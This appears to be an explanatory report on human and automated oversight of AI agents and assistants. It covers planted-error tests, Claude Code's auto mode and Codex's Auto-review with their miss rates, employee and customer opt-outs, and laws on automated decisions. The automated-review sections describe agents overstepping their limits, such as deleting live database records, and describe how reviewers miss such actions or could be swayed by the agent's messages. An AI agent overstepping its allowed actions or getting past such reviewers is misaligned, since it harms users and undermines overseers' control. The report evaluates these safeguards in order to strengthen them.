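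A deadline for each decision would probably do harm. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing. The retailer should therefore avoid judging reviewers by how many refunds they clear in an hour.

An employer could also plant known errors to check whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's swapped prompt was one such error, and it shows that this method can measure detection without causing harm. The retailer could insert fake refund requests that its payment system will never pay, and tell the employee afterwards which ones she missed.

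Anthropic reports no test of whether that feedback would make her more careful. Another of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees found that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, and said the discovery was a reminder to check more. The researchers note that it is unclear whether such renewed care lasts.

Planted errors might also help by making errors less rare. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command in a whole session, and they stopped 13.6% of these commands. Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of oversteps when they decided on every action, and seven of the 18 actions were oversteps. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped between 45% and 76% of forbidden requests, which made up half of all requests. The tasks and people differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

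The retailer could learn something useful from 20 planted errors. If an employee catches 10 of them, her true detection rate is probably between 27% and 73%, which is just enough to show that it exceeds the 25% the refund gate needs. If she catches three, the range is 3% to 38%, and the retailer would have to plant more before drawing a conclusion. The planted refunds must resemble real mistakes, because anyone would notice a $9,000 refund for a lamp. If staff are more alert because they expect planted errors, their detection rate may fall once the retailer stops planting them.

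## Watching, interrupting and automated reviewers

Asking an employee about every action takes her time and wears down her attention, so the retailer needs other ways to control its assistant. It can limit what the assistant is able to do, have someone watch it and step in to stop it, undo its mistakes, or check a sample of its work afterwards. It can also use an automated reviewer, a second AI model that judges the assistant's actions and refers only a few to a person.

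### Limits, stop buttons, undo and audits

Limits work even when nobody is paying attention. If the assistant can pay out at most $500 a day, a misread instruction can't cost more than that in daily refunds. By default, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can read files and edit those in one folder but can't use the internet. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the agent's limits and so needed no approval. But someone has to adjust the limits whenever the agent gets a new kind of job, and mistakes can still happen within them, such as ten wrong $50 refunds in a day.

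A stop button helps only if someone is watching and the action is slow enough to interrupt. If an assistant applies the wrong policy to 30 refunds and issues one a minute, an employee who notices after the third can stop the other 27. If it issues them all in four seconds, she can't stop any. Slowing the assistant down may help more than giving her a better monitoring screen. Since she can't watch all day, the software could alert her when refunds run at twice their usual rate, though this wouldn't catch an isolated wrong refund.

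Undo works for things the software controls, such as changes to a file, but it can't recall a sent email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions taken by agents that customers built on its models were irreversible. A Claude model made this estimate from individual actions, without seeing the customers' wider systems. If the estimate is right, an assistant that takes 10,000 actions a week would take about 80 that nobody can reverse. For the rest, someone still has to notice any mistake in time to undo it.

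An audit can find mistakes that nobody noticed. If 2% of refunds are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one wrong refund. If one deletion in 2,000 is wrong, a sample of the same size has only a 2.5% chance of including one, so audits are better at finding common mistakes than rare disasters. Audits also need records. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for Codex's automated reviewer, explains that the software stores transcripts of its reviews on the user's computer by default, so an employer would have to collect them before auditing them.

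### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

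Anthropic interprets this as a change of supervision strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because users who had stopped caring probably wouldn't interrupt more often. But the increase is small in absolute terms. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

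Interruptions are also a poor measure of how closely someone is watching for mistakes, because a user could interrupt often and still miss a dangerous command. When Claude sorted the reasons for interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Users also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves (14%).

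Anthropic acknowledges two other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the product's default settings at the time started everyone with manual approval. Longer turns could also explain the increase in interruptions. If experienced users' turns lasted 1.8 times as long, the same number of interruptions per minute would raise the share of interrupted turns from 5% to 9%.

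The users with 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day by the time the study appeared. These users may have trusted the tool more from the start. Following the same people over time would show whether they had changed.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), seems to support the more favourable interpretation. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions it analysed, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, compared with 12 for an expert. There was firm evidence of success in 28–33% of sessions by users of at least intermediate skill, compared with 15% for novices.

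So the people who let the agent do more at a time may be those who know what they want from it. But in this study "expertise" means knowledge of the task, so someone who has used Claude Code 750 times can still be a novice at tax law. A model rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude, so the study can't independently show that experts are better at catching Claude's mistakes.

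Anthropic would need to measure how often users stop the actions they should stop to distinguish a new strategy from growing complacency. It could look at automatically approved sessions in which the agent began something harmful that took long enough to interrupt, and compare the share each user stopped in their first 50 sessions with the share they stopped after 500. That share should hold steady or rise if users have only changed how they supervise, but fall if they have become complacent, even if they interrupt more often for other reasons. Harmful actions are rare, so planting harmless test actions that users should stop would give an answer sooner. Knowing whether users had the agent's window open while it worked would also help.

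Until someone collects such data, the study is good evidence that heavy users approve fewer actions individually, but only weak evidence that they watch the agent closely instead.

### How an automated reviewer works

In Claude Code's *auto mode* and Codex's *Auto-review*, a second model judges actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Neither product sends every action to it. The table summarises their current documentation.

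| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading files, most edits inside the project, and commands that a narrow rule allows | Anything within the sandbox's limits |
| What the reviewer judges | Most other actions, such as shell commands and internet requests | Requests to go beyond those limits, such as editing files elsewhere or reaching a blocked site |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions | A shortened conversation, including the agent's messages and the results of its actions |
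| What follows a refusal | The agent learns the reason and looks for another way | The agent must find a safer way, or stop and ask |
| When the software calls the user | After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session | After three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews |

The Codex reviewer can consider what the agent found, such as whether a folder was empty. But the agent's messages could also influence the reviewer, so Anthropic hides them from its own. Claude Code gives its reviewer some facts separately. For example, when a command could discard a programmer's unsaved changes, the software first checks whether there are any and gives the reviewer the result.

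Users can override some refusals. Anthropic divides its rules into hard blocks, which no request can lift, and soft blocks, which a specific request can. At the retailer, sending customer records to an outside address could be a hard block, and permanently deleting files a soft one. Asking to "permanently delete the 2019 order files" would lift the soft block, but "clean up the folder" would be too vague. In Codex, a user can approve one refused action for a single retry. OpenAI still sends the retry to the reviewer, which can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal.

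If Claude Code's reviewer fails to return a verdict, the software blocks the action. This is safer than Copilot Studio, where the agent goes ahead if a hook fails. In March, Anthropic ended an unattended run after repeated refusals, but according to its current documentation, the agent now keeps working without the refused action. This suits an assistant that can finish a report without one figure, but it is riskier if later steps assume that the refused action succeeded.

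Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request relies on them. This is in some tension with Anthropic's February study, which found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and recommended training models to recognise their own uncertainty. An automated reviewer doesn't replace those questions. If a customer bought two blue lamps and one arrived broken, the reviewer might classify refunding either lamp as safe, although only the customer knows which one was broken.

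### Published error rates

In Anthropic's March 2026 test, its automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of overreaching ones, a balance the company chose. The fast first check alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. A slower second check, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, removed most of the false alarms but let more overreaching actions through. Anthropic accepts that replacing careful review of every action with this system could be a step backwards.

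Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can produce more false alarms than real catches. Suppose one action in 1,000 goes too far. Out of 10,000 actions, the reviewer would correctly block about eight, miss about two and block about 40 harmless ones. A user looking through the refusals would find that five out of six were mistakes. She might get used to overruling them, just as people get used to approving prompts.

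The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a refusal, which Anthropic takes as evidence that auto mode is useful there. The refusals alone don't show that the reviewer prevented harm, because false alarms could account for them. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each, according to Anthropic's study of expertise. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, about 15% of such sessions would include a refusal even if the agent never did anything wrong. Gusto's sessions may be shorter, and the reviewer has changed since March, so the figure for Gusto may be different.

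Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stopped for human input about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In their illustrative count, 720 actions went beyond the agent's limits, and each would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

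This measures convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would never interrupt anyone. For safety, the more relevant figure is that OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped, missing 9.7%. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17%, but it was tested on real incidents. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so these results don't establish that OpenAI's reviewer is better.

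OpenAI's reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved. Some of the other 0.9% may have deserved refusal, since users sometimes approve actions they shouldn't. Both companies tested their own products on their own employees' work or on cases they had prepared. Neither test shows how often a reviewer would approve a wrong refund, which can look ordinary unless the reviewer checks the order.

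Anthropic's March figures also describe an older reviewer, as the company has since changed the underlying model and some of the rules. In March, the reviewer was meant to block an agent from sending changes straight to a program's main version. According to the current documentation, the reviewer now allows this by default, although a project's own settings can forbid it. A company that wants a colleague to read every change first should enforce that with its own rule.

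### The flagged sessions

Anthropic compared the two kinds of approval in daily use by looking at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent's actions did and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity.

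These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind. If auto-mode sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged, seriously harmful sessions would be more common in auto mode than in manual mode, despite the lower percentage. For example, if Anthropic flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, 63 of the manual sessions and 72 of the auto-mode sessions would be seriously harmful.

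Users also chose their mode. Anthropic advises people to review actions manually for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users followed that advice, the manual group would contain more tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm. Manual approval could then look worse even if it prevented more harm on any given task.

Some "manual" sessions may also have involved little human approval. By June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain shell commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules, so part of its advantage may come from checking commands that nobody would otherwise have checked. This benefits those users, but it doesn't show that the automated reviewer is better than a person who reads the prompt.

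The grading may also have favoured auto mode. In March, Anthropic's reviewer most often failed by treating a vague request as permission. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would have classified some of the harm that the reviewer let through as requested by the user and left it out of the 2.4%. Anthropic does not report that people checked the grades.

When Anthropic changed the default in August, it could have run a fairer test by switching randomly chosen accounts a few weeks early, counting serious harm across all sessions, and asking people to grade a sample without knowing which mode each session used. The flagged sessions give some reason to think auto mode isn't much worse than manual approval as people actually use it, but they don't establish that it more than halves serious harm.

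### From option to default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in late March 2026, extended it to its Pro plan in May, and made it available through other companies' cloud services in June. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, but Enterprise customers still had to turn it on.

Since version 2.1.283, released after mid-September, Claude Code has started in auto mode on every plan when someone uses it in a terminal or the Visual Studio Code editor. The exception is for organisations using Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, whose sessions start with manual approval. In recent versions, unattended runs also start in manual mode, and the software refuses any action that needs approval unless the operator has arranged for it in advance.

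On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team customers. It said it would email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. The change brings automated review to people who use Claude for work other than programming, but the evidence Anthropic published for it comes from Claude Code, where users can often undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version of a file. An office worker can't take back an email that an assistant sent to the wrong client.

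### Whether this is human oversight

Trębacz and colleagues describe their system as working "without synchronous human oversight", meaning that no person judges each action as it happens. An administrator still decides which services the reviewer should trust and can require a prompt for particular actions even in auto mode. The reviewer helps to protect human decisions. If a user tells Claude Code to wait for her review before releasing software, the reviewer should block the release until she says otherwise, regardless of the agent's own assessment. By default, it also stops the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved.

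Manual prompts that only require someone to click a button often provide little oversight. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did.

But both products call the user only after the automated reviewer has already blocked several actions. If the reviewer wrongly allows an action, the user gets no prompt and may find out only from the damage. At the retailer, the reviewer could approve a refund it should have blocked, and no employee would be alerted.

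Instructions to the reviewer are also less reliable than fixed rules, because the reviewer has to interpret them. It can lose a condition the user set early in a long conversation when the software shortens the record. One programmer's exception can override a company's soft block. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a central rule that blocks them before the reviewer is consulted.

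In its February study, Anthropic argues that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. It warns governments against requiring such approval, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in reducing that friction, but the evidence on how people answer prompts supports its warning. Its own standard is still demanding, because an employee who first learns of a wrong refund from the month's accounts never had a chance to intervene.

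The retailer could more credibly claim human oversight if someone regularly checked a random sample of the actions the reviewer had allowed and could tighten the reviewer's rules or recover the money. These checks would find errors slowly. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 refunds a week, 20 of them wrong, and the reviewer misses 17% of those. Only about one in 290 of the refunds it allows would then be wrong. A weekly sample of 50 would have a 16% chance of including at least one wrong refund, and the chance of finding one would reach 82% only after about ten weeks.

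## Declining the AI: switches, defaults and a route to a person

Checking a sample of the assistant's work does little to help someone who doesn't want the assistant involved at all. An employee may prefer to write her own replies, and a customer may want a person to read his complaint.

### Four refusals

A person can decline to use an AI feature, to let an AI process or record their data, to be served by an AI, or to accept an AI's decision. Software often allows only one of these refusals.

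Google says administrators can turn off its Gemini assistant in Google Drive, but employees can still ask Gemini in Gmail about Drive files.

Other controls protect data but leave the feature on. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) describes a label that stops Microsoft's Copilot assistant and similar services from analysing files it is applied to. Topedia's *New Microsoft 365 Copilot data processing control for Enhanced Personalization* (2025) describes a setting that controls whether Microsoft may use a person's chats, emails and meeting transcripts to personalise Copilot. No Copilot feature used that permission at the time, so people who refused it did not lose any features.

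A customer who asks for a person may get one who has no power to change what the assistant decided. Another customer may be happy to chat with the assistant but want a person to reconsider the refund it refused. The retailer could satisfy the second customer by having an employee decide disputed refunds afresh, without staffing the chat. Some of these ways of declining the AI are legal rights, which the next section covers.

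### What employees can switch off

Microsoft's *Connected experiences in Office* explains that people with a personal account can choose whether to have Office features that analyse their documents. With a work account, the administrator decides, and the employee sees no option in the menu. If the administrator does nothing, the features are available.

The table compares several settings, as Microsoft and Google describe them.

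| Setting | Starting position | Who can change it | What else changes when it is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in desktop Word, Excel and PowerPoint, personal account | On | The user, separately in each app on each device | Anyone else using that device loses Copilot in that app too |
| Office features that analyse content, work account | On | The administrator | Copilot disappears from Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote, along with tools such as translation and suggested replies |
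| Smart features in Google Workspace | Off in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the UK; on elsewhere | The administrator sets the default, and each user can override it | Gemini's drafts and summaries go, and so do personalised search and calendar entries made from emails |
| Gemini in a single Google app | On | The administrator, in some editions | Gemini in other apps can still use that app's data |

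Google gives employees the stronger right to refuse. According to its *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features*, a user can disable all the Gemini features in Workspace even if the administrator has turned them on. But the same switch controls useful features that have little to do with Gemini. Google says that an employee who turns it off to avoid AI drafts also stops seeing her flights in her calendar.

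Microsoft's personal users once faced a similar trade-off because they could remove Copilot only by turning off every feature that analyses content. These features included automatic alt text, which describes images for people who can't see them, so the choice could leave blind colleagues without those descriptions. Microsoft has since added a separate checkbox for Copilot, but users have to clear it in each app on each computer. The phone and web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint don't have the checkbox, and hiding the Copilot icon doesn't turn Copilot off.

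Microsoft's instructions for the checkbox cover only personal accounts, but two American university employers give similar instructions to their own users. University System of New Hampshire's *M365* tells users they can turn Copilot on or off in the desktop apps. Purdue University's *How to Remove Copilot from Microsoft 365 Apps* gives steps for users to follow but says they must also file a support ticket, which leaves a record of who asked. IT staff then add them to a group for which the Copilot Chat button is disabled.

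In Outlook, employees can sometimes turn Copilot off more selectively than their administrator can. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, no central policy turns Copilot off in Outlook alone, although users can do it themselves. If the retailer wanted its shop staff to have Copilot for spreadsheets but not for customers' emails, it would have to ask each of them to turn it off in Outlook. Microsoft's *Copilot settings in classic Outlook for Windows* (2026) announced a switch for this in the older Windows version in June, and Microsoft revised the timetable in August.

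An employer that hasn't bought Copilot may still have employees who use it, because Microsoft lets them use a personal Copilot subscription on work documents unless an administrator blocks this.

Meetings are different because one person's choice affects every participant. Digital Citizen's how-to guide, *Disable Copilot in Office 365 (Microsoft 365)*, explains that an administrator can switch Copilot off in Teams meetings whatever the users prefer. That setting doesn't help a participant who objects to Copilot in one particular meeting and has to raise it with the others.

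### Why the starting position matters

Many people keep the default setting. Changing it takes effort, some people take the default as a recommendation, and others don't know the setting exists.

Suppose 30 of the retailer's 100 employees want AI drafts, 30 don't, and 40 have no preference. Of those who dislike the setting they are given, one in three changes it. If drafts are on by default, ten people turn them off and usage is 90%, but if drafts are off by default, ten people turn them on and usage is 10%, even though the staff's preferences are the same. A manager who sees 90% usage should therefore not conclude that the staff like the drafts. He would learn more by asking employees to choose when they first open the program.

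Whether an AI feature is on by default often depends on where the employer is based. Google's smart features are one example. Another is Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks that Microsoft offered to early adopters in March 2026 (*Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*, 2026). It was on by default for eligible organisations but off for those in the European Union, because of Microsoft's rules on keeping European data in Europe. Employees still had to install Cowork before using it, so the default only made it available to them.

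A button's position can also affect how many people use a feature. Microsoft pins Copilot Chat by default for most eligible users. Since January 2026, administrators have been unable to remove it from the menu of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, though they can still block access altogether. Microsoft's *Updated UI for Copilot Chat entry point in Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (2025) announced that the button would move from the toolbar into the document itself, so that people would find and use it more easily. This may well help employees who would like Copilot but haven't noticed it, but it is an annoyance for those who have already decided against using it.

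Vendors can remove an AI feature as easily as they add one, and users have little say in either, even if they rely on the feature. From 15 April 2026, people without a paid licence lost Copilot inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote, according to Purdue University's *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users*.

### When refusing has a price at work

An employee isn't really free to switch off the assistant if doing so damages her standing with her employer. Microsoft's usage reports for Copilot Chat show administrators the number of active users and the average number of prompts per user. These are group figures, but a manager with a team of five who sees four active users knows that someone isn't using it. Microsoft also stores people's prompts and Copilot's answers, and administrators can search them. These records show what an employee needed help with,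 and an employee who has none may stand out.

A target can make AI compulsory in practice even if employees are allowed to turn it off. The doubling target at the company with 802 developers, for example, would be hard to reach without AI. Suppose the retailer raises its daily quota from 45 replies to 60 because it expects the drafts to save time. An employee who writes 45 good replies a day without the drafts may still turn them off, but she will now miss her quota. If the drafts save no time, as at the Dutch hospital, the colleagues who use them will miss it too.

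Counting prompts is even worse. An employee whose appraisal depends on how many prompts she sends can raise the number without improving her work by asking the assistant to reword every email and then discarding the results.

Other employees may hide that they use AI because of a stigma like the one Ulloa and colleagues found among product managers. This makes review harder, because a colleague who thinks a person wrote the text may not check whether the order number in it exists. An employer that wants honest answers about who uses the assistant has to make sure that neither answer leads to a worse appraisal.

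Employers have good reasons to want everyone to use the same system. Customers with the same complaint should get the same offer, which is easier to arrange if one assistant proposes them all. A single approved tool is also easier to secure than a different one for each employee. If some staff handle complaints outside the assistant, reports based on its records will omit those complaints. Firms also already decide which payment system their staff use. And an employee who works more slowly without the assistant may leave colleagues with a longer queue.

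The employee is responsible for what she sends, so if she can write a better apology without the AI draft, refusing it is good judgement. She may also worry about losing a skill she no longer practises, or object to the technology on principle. Refusals can be useful to the employer too, because if ten people on one team switch the drafts off, there may be something wrong with the drafts.

An employer's case for requiring staff to use an AI assistant is strongest where other people depend on a shared record, such as the history of refunds on an order. It is much weaker for the wording of a letter, which anyone can read and judge. A retailer could reasonably require all employees to log refunds in the assistant but let them write to customers in their own way, and assess them by whether the customers' problems get solved.

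### One participant says no to the notetaker

Six people at the retailer meet every Monday to discuss complaints, and five of them want an AI notetaker. The warehouse manager doesn't, because he sometimes wonders aloud which of his staff packed the broken plates and doesn't want those remarks in a searchable transcript.

A five-to-one vote would ignore how much more the decision affects the manager than the other five. If someone spends 15 minutes writing up the meeting by hand instead, that costs $7.50 at $30 an hour. For a routine meeting, this is a small price for letting the manager speak freely, and the other five can take turns writing the notes.

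Each compromise has a drawback. If his words are left out of the transcript, a colleague's reply, such as "So you think it was Tom?", can still reveal what he said. Asking him to leave the room removes the person who knows most about the plates. Pausing the notetaker works if he can tell in advance when the conversation will turn to his staff. The participants could also keep a short summary and delete the transcript, which may satisfy him if he objects to a permanent record, but not if he objects to an AI processing what he says.

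The balance changes if one of the five is deaf and follows the discussion through the live transcript. Minutes an hour later can't replace that, so the retailer should run live captions and save nothing. If the manager objects even to captions, his colleague's need should come first, because she can't take part without them and he can discuss his suspicions privately with his boss.

Someone should ask him before the meeting. If he first learns of the notetaker from a notice on the screen as everyone sits down, he has to object in front of five colleagues, one of whom may decide his pay, so his silence is weak evidence that he agrees. Tom isn't in the room and nobody has asked him, which is another reason to leave the notetaker off until someone has a reason to start it.

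### Consent in the consulting room

A patient whose doctor wants software to listen to the visit and draft the notes is in a weaker position than the warehouse manager. She needs the doctor's help and may not want to seem difficult. But she may benefit if the doctor can look at her instead of a keyboard, so a clinic has a fair case for asking.

To make a real choice about being recorded, a patient needs to know whether the software keeps the recording, who can hear it and for how long, whether the software company may use it for its own purposes, and what happens if she says no. If she does, the doctor should write the notes himself, and nothing else about the visit should change. Asking at check-in gives her time to think. But she can't know then that she will end up talking about her husband's drinking, so she also has to be able to stop the recording partway through the visit.

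Agreeing to one use of AI doesn't mean agreeing to others. A patient might refuse to be recorded but not mind an AI summarising the notes the doctor types. A single signature for "AI tools" wouldn't show that difference.

Cavalier and colleagues found that satisfaction dropped slightly when replies disclosed the use of AI, which gives clinics a small incentive to say little about it. The effect may differ for recorded visits, but it is a reason for clinics to require disclosure rather than leave it to each doctor. A high consent rate wouldn't show that the arrangement works, because it would include patients who felt unable to refuse. The clinic could ask a sample of patients afterwards whether they knew they could refuse.

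### Why customers avoid chatbots

Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, found that the process of using a chatbot puts people off more than talking to a machine does.

They first asked 400 people about a recent contact with customer service. Almost four in five chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with a quarter to a third of those who dealt with a person. But chatbots had resolved only 34–42% of requests, while people had resolved 79–87%. Someone who starts with a chatbot therefore gets a quick answer or, more often, has to start again with somebody else.

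Their first experiment reproduced this choice. Participants could queue for a server that always solved the problem, or start at once with one that might fail and, if it did, queue for a second server. Each person made 33 such choices and then sat through three of them in real time, so choosing a slower option meant actually waiting longer. The analysis covered 597 people.

Someone who cared only about saving time would have chosen the chatbot's route in about 5.5 of every 11 choices. In one version, Kagan and colleagues removed every mention of chatbots and all uncertainty, so that this route always had two stages of known length. Participants chose it only about 4.4 times in 11, so they were willing to lose time to avoid a handover. Adding the risk of failure made them choose it even less often. Calling the first server a chatbot made a clear difference only when the waits were longer.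 In a separate test where the routes differed only in that label, 51 of 100 people chose the chatbot.

The waits in the experiment averaged 40 or 80 seconds in total, and participants had no real problem to resolve, such as a broken lamp or a missing refund. Distrust of machines may matter more when a wrong answer costs money. When Kagan and colleagues made the difference between the chatbot and the live agents more realistic, for example by having research assistants play the agents, aversion to the chatbot grew somewhat.

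They also tested two ways to make people more willing to use the chatbot. Displaying the average total time for each route raised chatbot use by up to 20 percentage points when waits were longer, but had no clear effect when they were short. More people chose a chatbot that told them when it couldn't help than one that always gave an answer, right or wrong, but only when waits were short. At least in that setting, being open about the chatbot's limits benefited both the firm and the customer. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, a journal article that appears to report the same research, concludes that a firm adding a chatbot also has to rethink its staffing and queues.

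Consultancy surveys also find low use. Gartner (2026) asked 3,566 customers about their latest contact with customer service, and only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant. 49% said they would have used one if the company had provided it, so part of the gap may come from companies that had none, rather than from customers who changed their minds. Only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, and 87% considered access to a person essential when companies use generative AI in customer service.

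Chatbot use was about as low three years earlier, when Gartner (2023) put it at 8% of 497 customers. Gartner also reported that only a quarter of those users would use the same chatbot again, but 8% of 497 is about 40 people, so a quarter is roughly ten. Gartner sells advice to customer service managers, the audience for these figures.

### A person at the end of a long queue

A retailer tells customers on its website that they can speak to an employee at any time. The wait is 30 minutes and the conversation takes five, so a customer who insists on a person needs 35 minutes. The chatbot answers immediately, takes five minutes and solves 40% of problems. If the chatbot fails, the customer joins the back of the same queue for an employee.

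Starting with the chatbot takes an average of 5 + 0.6 × 35 = 26 minutes, nine fewer than going straight to a person. But six in ten customers spend 40 minutes, and they will remember the experience better than the others.

More generally, let p be the share of problems the chatbot solves, b the time it takes, and T the total time needed to wait for a person and talk to one. Starting with the chatbot saves time on average if

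p × T > b.

With a 35-minute total, the chatbot needs to solve only one problem in seven. If the queue were two minutes long, the total would be seven minutes and the chatbot would have to solve more than 71%. The retailer can therefore make a poor chatbot the quickest choice by understaffing its phone line. More customers would then use the chatbot, and a manager might report this as a preference for it.

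The retailer has a case too. If 1,000 customers a week start with the chatbot and it solves 40% of their problems, employees have 400 fewer conversations, which saves about 33 hours, or $1,000. Shops without chatbots also have queues, and a customer who wants a person to read out a delivery date makes everyone behind her wait. The retailer doesn't owe her an instant answer from an employee.

A fair test is whether customers who refuse the chatbot wait longer than they did before the retailer introduced it. If they do, the retailer has cut too many staff and is penalizing them for refusing; otherwise, the change has not made them worse off.

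Some improvements would cost the retailer little. It could let customers join the queue first and try the chatbot while they wait. Customers the chatbot couldn't help would then spend 35 minutes instead of 40. The chatbot should also pass on what customers have typed, as Gartner recommends, so that they don't explain the problem twice.

Kagan and colleagues modelled a different remedy, in which customers the chatbot had failed to help waited 10% less than those who went straight to a person. At best, this cut estimated staffing costs by 12–15%, depending on how capable the chatbot was. But the model kept the average wait the same, so customers who had declined the chatbot waited longer. Holding a customer's place in the queue is fairer, because it doesn't push anyone else back.

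The retailer should put reports of danger straight through to an employee. A customer whose new lamp is giving off smoke should not have to wait 30 minutes, however short the average wait is. An employee who handles a disputed refund also needs the authority to grant it.

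## What the law counts as human review, and when people may refuse

A customer who wants a person to reconsider a refused refund depends on the retailer's goodwill unless a law gives him the right to a review. Most laws on automated decisions deal with jobs, credit, housing, health care and public benefits, so they will rarely cover a $70 refund but will often cover the retailer's decisions about its own staff.

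Some of these laws forbid firms to leave a decision entirely to software, and others require a person to check the decision. Some let the people affected opt out beforehand or have the decision reviewed afterwards. A few newer laws let customers insist on talking to a human.

### Decisions that software may not make alone

The best-known ban is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

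A decision can still count as "solely" automated if somebody clicks "confirm" on it. European data protection regulators said in their 2018 guidance that a token gesture isn't enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. An Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view in 2023, in a case that Uber drivers brought over deactivated accounts. It found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in the deactivations.

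The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise she couldn't demand an explanation of the score from the agency, and the bank usually wouldn't have one.

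So an employer that buys a performance score and nearly always follows it can't assume that a manager's signature takes the decision outside Article 22. The court didn't say how much reliance counts as strong.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a firm could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The AI omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026, changed the EU's AI Act but not Article 22. Article 22's current wording applies unless the EU adopts the proposed change.

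The UK has replaced most of the ban with safeguards. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed firms to automate most significant decisions if they tell people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, but the Act doesn't define "meaningful" further.

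The EU's Platform Work Directive has a stricter rule for people who find work through an app, such as delivery riders. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate their accounts. The people overseeing the system need competence, training and the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for overriding it. This protection matters because reviewers who fear for their jobs have a reason to agree with the software. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive doesn't cover the retailer's own shop staff.

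### California's duty to corroborate

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will apply from 1 July 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Such systems include software that produces a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement. The rules cover public and private employers of any size, according to *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by the law firm CDF Labor Law.

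An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must also direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output to discipline or dismiss anyone.

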